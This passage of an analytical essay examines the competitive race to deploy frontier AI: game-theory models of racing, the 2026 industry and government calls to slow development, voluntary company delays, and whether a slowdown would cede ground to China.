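Letting the rival deploy first is worth −$200 billion, because the loser faces the same danger and gets none of the prize. So each player hurries to deploy a system it expects to lose money on. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", which in this example runs from $12.5 billion to $262.5 billion. Doubling the cost of the disaster leaves the lower limit unchanged and raises the upper limit to $512.5 billion. A worse disaster therefore doesn't deter anyone, because the players face the same risk of it whoever deploys.

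Fear of disaster can even make a player hurry if it thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If the rival's system had a 30 percent chance of causing the disaster, deploying first would spare the player another $100 billion of expected harm. Tan attributes this reasoning to the leaders of several AI companies, including Anthropic's. Amodei says his "race to the top" means setting an example that rivals feel pressure to follow, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits, though, that leading the field also speeds it up.

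Tan's argument depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy the system soon anyway. If both players held back, each would get zero, which is much better than losing $130 billion. Tan discusses earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that players can settle on restraint if they choose before the race begins and would lose more from a disaster than they would gain by moving first. Tan thinks it is too late for that, because the race has already started. But the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model are already racing too, and they can stop if they trust and can monitor each other. The "suicide region" therefore seems a good description of a race in which trust has collapsed, but it gives little reason to think that trust must collapse.

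Tan also suggests two remedies. One is to make the winner share the prize. In the example, the loser would have to get about 49 percent for the players to wait as long as is best for them jointly. The other is to make each player post a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys a system without an independent safety certificate. The right deposit in the example would be $2 trillion, which Tan admits nobody could pay, though a smaller one would still help.

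### The calls to slow down in 2026

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh open their paper with this exchange, which matches the problem in the payoff table almost exactly.

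Later in the year, more than 1,100 AI workers signed a statement asking the US government to help pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter. In September, Amodei borrowed the statement's title, "Pacing the Frontier", for a plan with three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
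2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did. The second step would need at least the leading American companies to take part. He also said pacing didn't mean halting progress.

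Amodei's rivals were surprisingly supportive of his call to slow frontier development. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Altman said OpenAI would also let in evaluators. Hassabis said Amodei's essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that the details still needed work. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that Altman welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption from antitrust rules.

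Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed. According to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, he said AI companies already had strong incentives to make their systems safe, and that Meta had delayed its Muse agent without asking its rivals to do the same. If he is right about the incentives, the payoff table is wrong and each company will be careful for its own sake. Meta's delay shows that a company can choose to hold back a particular product, but not that it will do so when it believes it is weeks away from a decisive lead.

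President Trump rejected a slowdown. He called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy" and said the United States had to stay ahead of China, according to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*. China's president, Xi Jinping, called for more international cooperation at a summit in New Delhi and suggested a global pact on governing AI, according to Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA*. He also urged countries to share open-source technology. That would make it easier for everyone to catch up, so his speech is hard to count as support for slowing down.

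On September 29, the leaders of six companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord with Trump. They promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in outside evaluators and put independent board members in charge of oversight, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

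The accord helps most with the first of Askell and colleagues' five conditions, trust between companies. Outside evaluators could help build that trust, because companies have little reason to believe a rival's promise to slow down if nobody can check it. But none of the accord's promises limits how fast a company can develop AI, and the accord does nothing to make outpacing rivals less profitable.

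### What companies have done on their own

Some companies slowed down without waiting for an agreement. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after its own security incidents, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic's delay is a better test of whether a company will voluntarily give up part of a lead, because Anthropic had no such emergency.

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if its safety and security work wasn't far enough along by then. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would halve a three-month lead. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

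Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, in The Straits Times, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's wait is also less of a sacrifice because its researchers can keep using older models and work on safety is exempt. The gap between 14 and 60 days roughly indicates how much longer Anthropic would wait if its rivals had to wait too.

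In the simplest race model, no company slows down alone, so Anthropic's delay is evidence against that model. The delay fits the idea that companies will accept a small loss when unsure what their rivals will do, but it is weak evidence that they would accept a large one.

Earlier promises are a reason for caution. In 2023, Anthropic said it would define the safety measures for each level of dangerous capability before its models reached the level below. When it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level of protection in May 2025, it hadn't fully done so for the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that its 2024 revision of the policy defined which capabilities would trigger the fourth level.

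In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Under its new policy, a company in the lead should delay a dangerous model until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a lead. OpenAI's safety framework, as revised in April 2025, similarly allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the decision publicly.

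Such exceptions are understandable. If a dangerous system is already on the market, a second company may prevent little harm by holding back a similar one. And a company that expects to abandon an unconditional promise under pressure does better to say so in advance. But the exceptions also let the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. If company A relaxes its safeguards because company B has none, company C can cite both to justify relaxing its own.

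In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. That would remove the reason to rush, but OpenAI would first have to agree that the other project was safe enough and close enough to success, and a company that badly wants to win can usually find a reason to doubt both.

### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

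Much of the opposition to slowing down comes from people who worry that Chinese companies would carry on at full speed. Amodei shares part of this concern. He opposes a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep the export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips. Anthropic argued in an essay that democracies must lead in AI and that they have a substantial lead in computing power.

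In December, the newsletter ChinaTalk published an analysis of what Chinese developers would do if American ones slowed down. It uses Epoch AI's estimate, based on public release dates, that Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average. The article would add about two months to that because American companies often keep their best models internal for a while.

The gap would be wider if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American ones. The top American labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, which should put them about 13 months ahead. According to IFP, an American think tank, Chinese labs make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. ChinaTalk puts the total gain slightly higher because Chinese labs can also steal secrets, read about new methods, and buy training data for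 a fraction of what the leaders paid a few months earlier.

If American companies slow down, Chinese companies lose some of the benefit of copying them. The author argues that if American companies kept building models but waited an extra six months to release them, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer for anything new to copy, so the gap might stay the same or grow. If the US government limited the American companies' computing power instead, the author expects them to lose part of their lead but probably not all of it. On the figures above, each halving of their advantage in computing power would shorten their lead by about three months. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes the same point about copying and adds that the models Chinese companies could steal would be less advanced.

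One objection is that Chinese companies get more out of each chip. One reply is that companies with more computing power can run more experiments, and that American companies can copy China's discoveries too. Another objection is that American companies may already have made copying much harder. Anthropic says early evidence shows a drop of 90 to 99 percent in the data that others harvest from its models by distillation, though it expects attackers to find ways around its defenses. If the defenses hold, the American lead should grow, but a slowdown would do less to slow China, because Chinese companies would already be working mostly on their own.

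The estimates also come from years when people did most AI research. If a Chinese company used AI to speed up its own research while the law stopped American companies from doing so, a seven-month lead could disappear faster than past trends suggest. The evidence on how much distillation helps is also thin, as the author admits.

A delay of a few months would probably leave American companies ahead, especially if they mainly delayed releases. The claim that any slowdown would give China the lead therefore looks too strong. During a halt of several years, however, Chinese companies could catch up with existing models and then pass them, so a halt that long would require an agreement with China.

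ABC News reports that Amodei thinks the easiest agreement would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing to limit how fast AI can improve itself would be harder still. He says a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". The United States has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could build some of the trust needed for a larger agreement, though it wouldn't slow either country down.

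### Do the leaders just want to stay ahead?

Some executives and investors suspect that the biggest AI companies want rules that protect them from smaller competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says that only the leaders can afford large legal teams, so they would write the rules and, in Freedom Bunker's paraphrase, "close the club behind them". He also complains that Amodei talks a lot about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down.

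An agreement among competitors to slow down deserves suspicion, because companies that agree to release fewer products can often charge more for existing ones. Antitrust law exists largely to prevent such deals. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators. The company would also benefit if the law forced Google to accept delays that Anthropic has already chosen.

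A limit on the speed of AI development can hurt the leading company most. Anthropic's 14-day rule applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a company that is still catching up could use its newest model for research immediately. A law written this way would let smaller companies close the gap. The delay in training also puts Anthropic at a disadvantage now, even if Congress never passes such a law.

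Audits are more likely to keep small companies out, because much of the cost of an audit is fixed. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by exempting companies whose models are well behind the most capable ones. They could also answer Le Pogam's complaint about officials by limiting how long any order to stop can last and letting companies challenge it in court. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports slowing down to get alignment right but warns against leaving oversight to a handful of companies, according to The Indian Express. Because a company can have selfish reasons for supporting a good rule, it makes sense to judge the proposals by who would have to slow down and who would check that they did.
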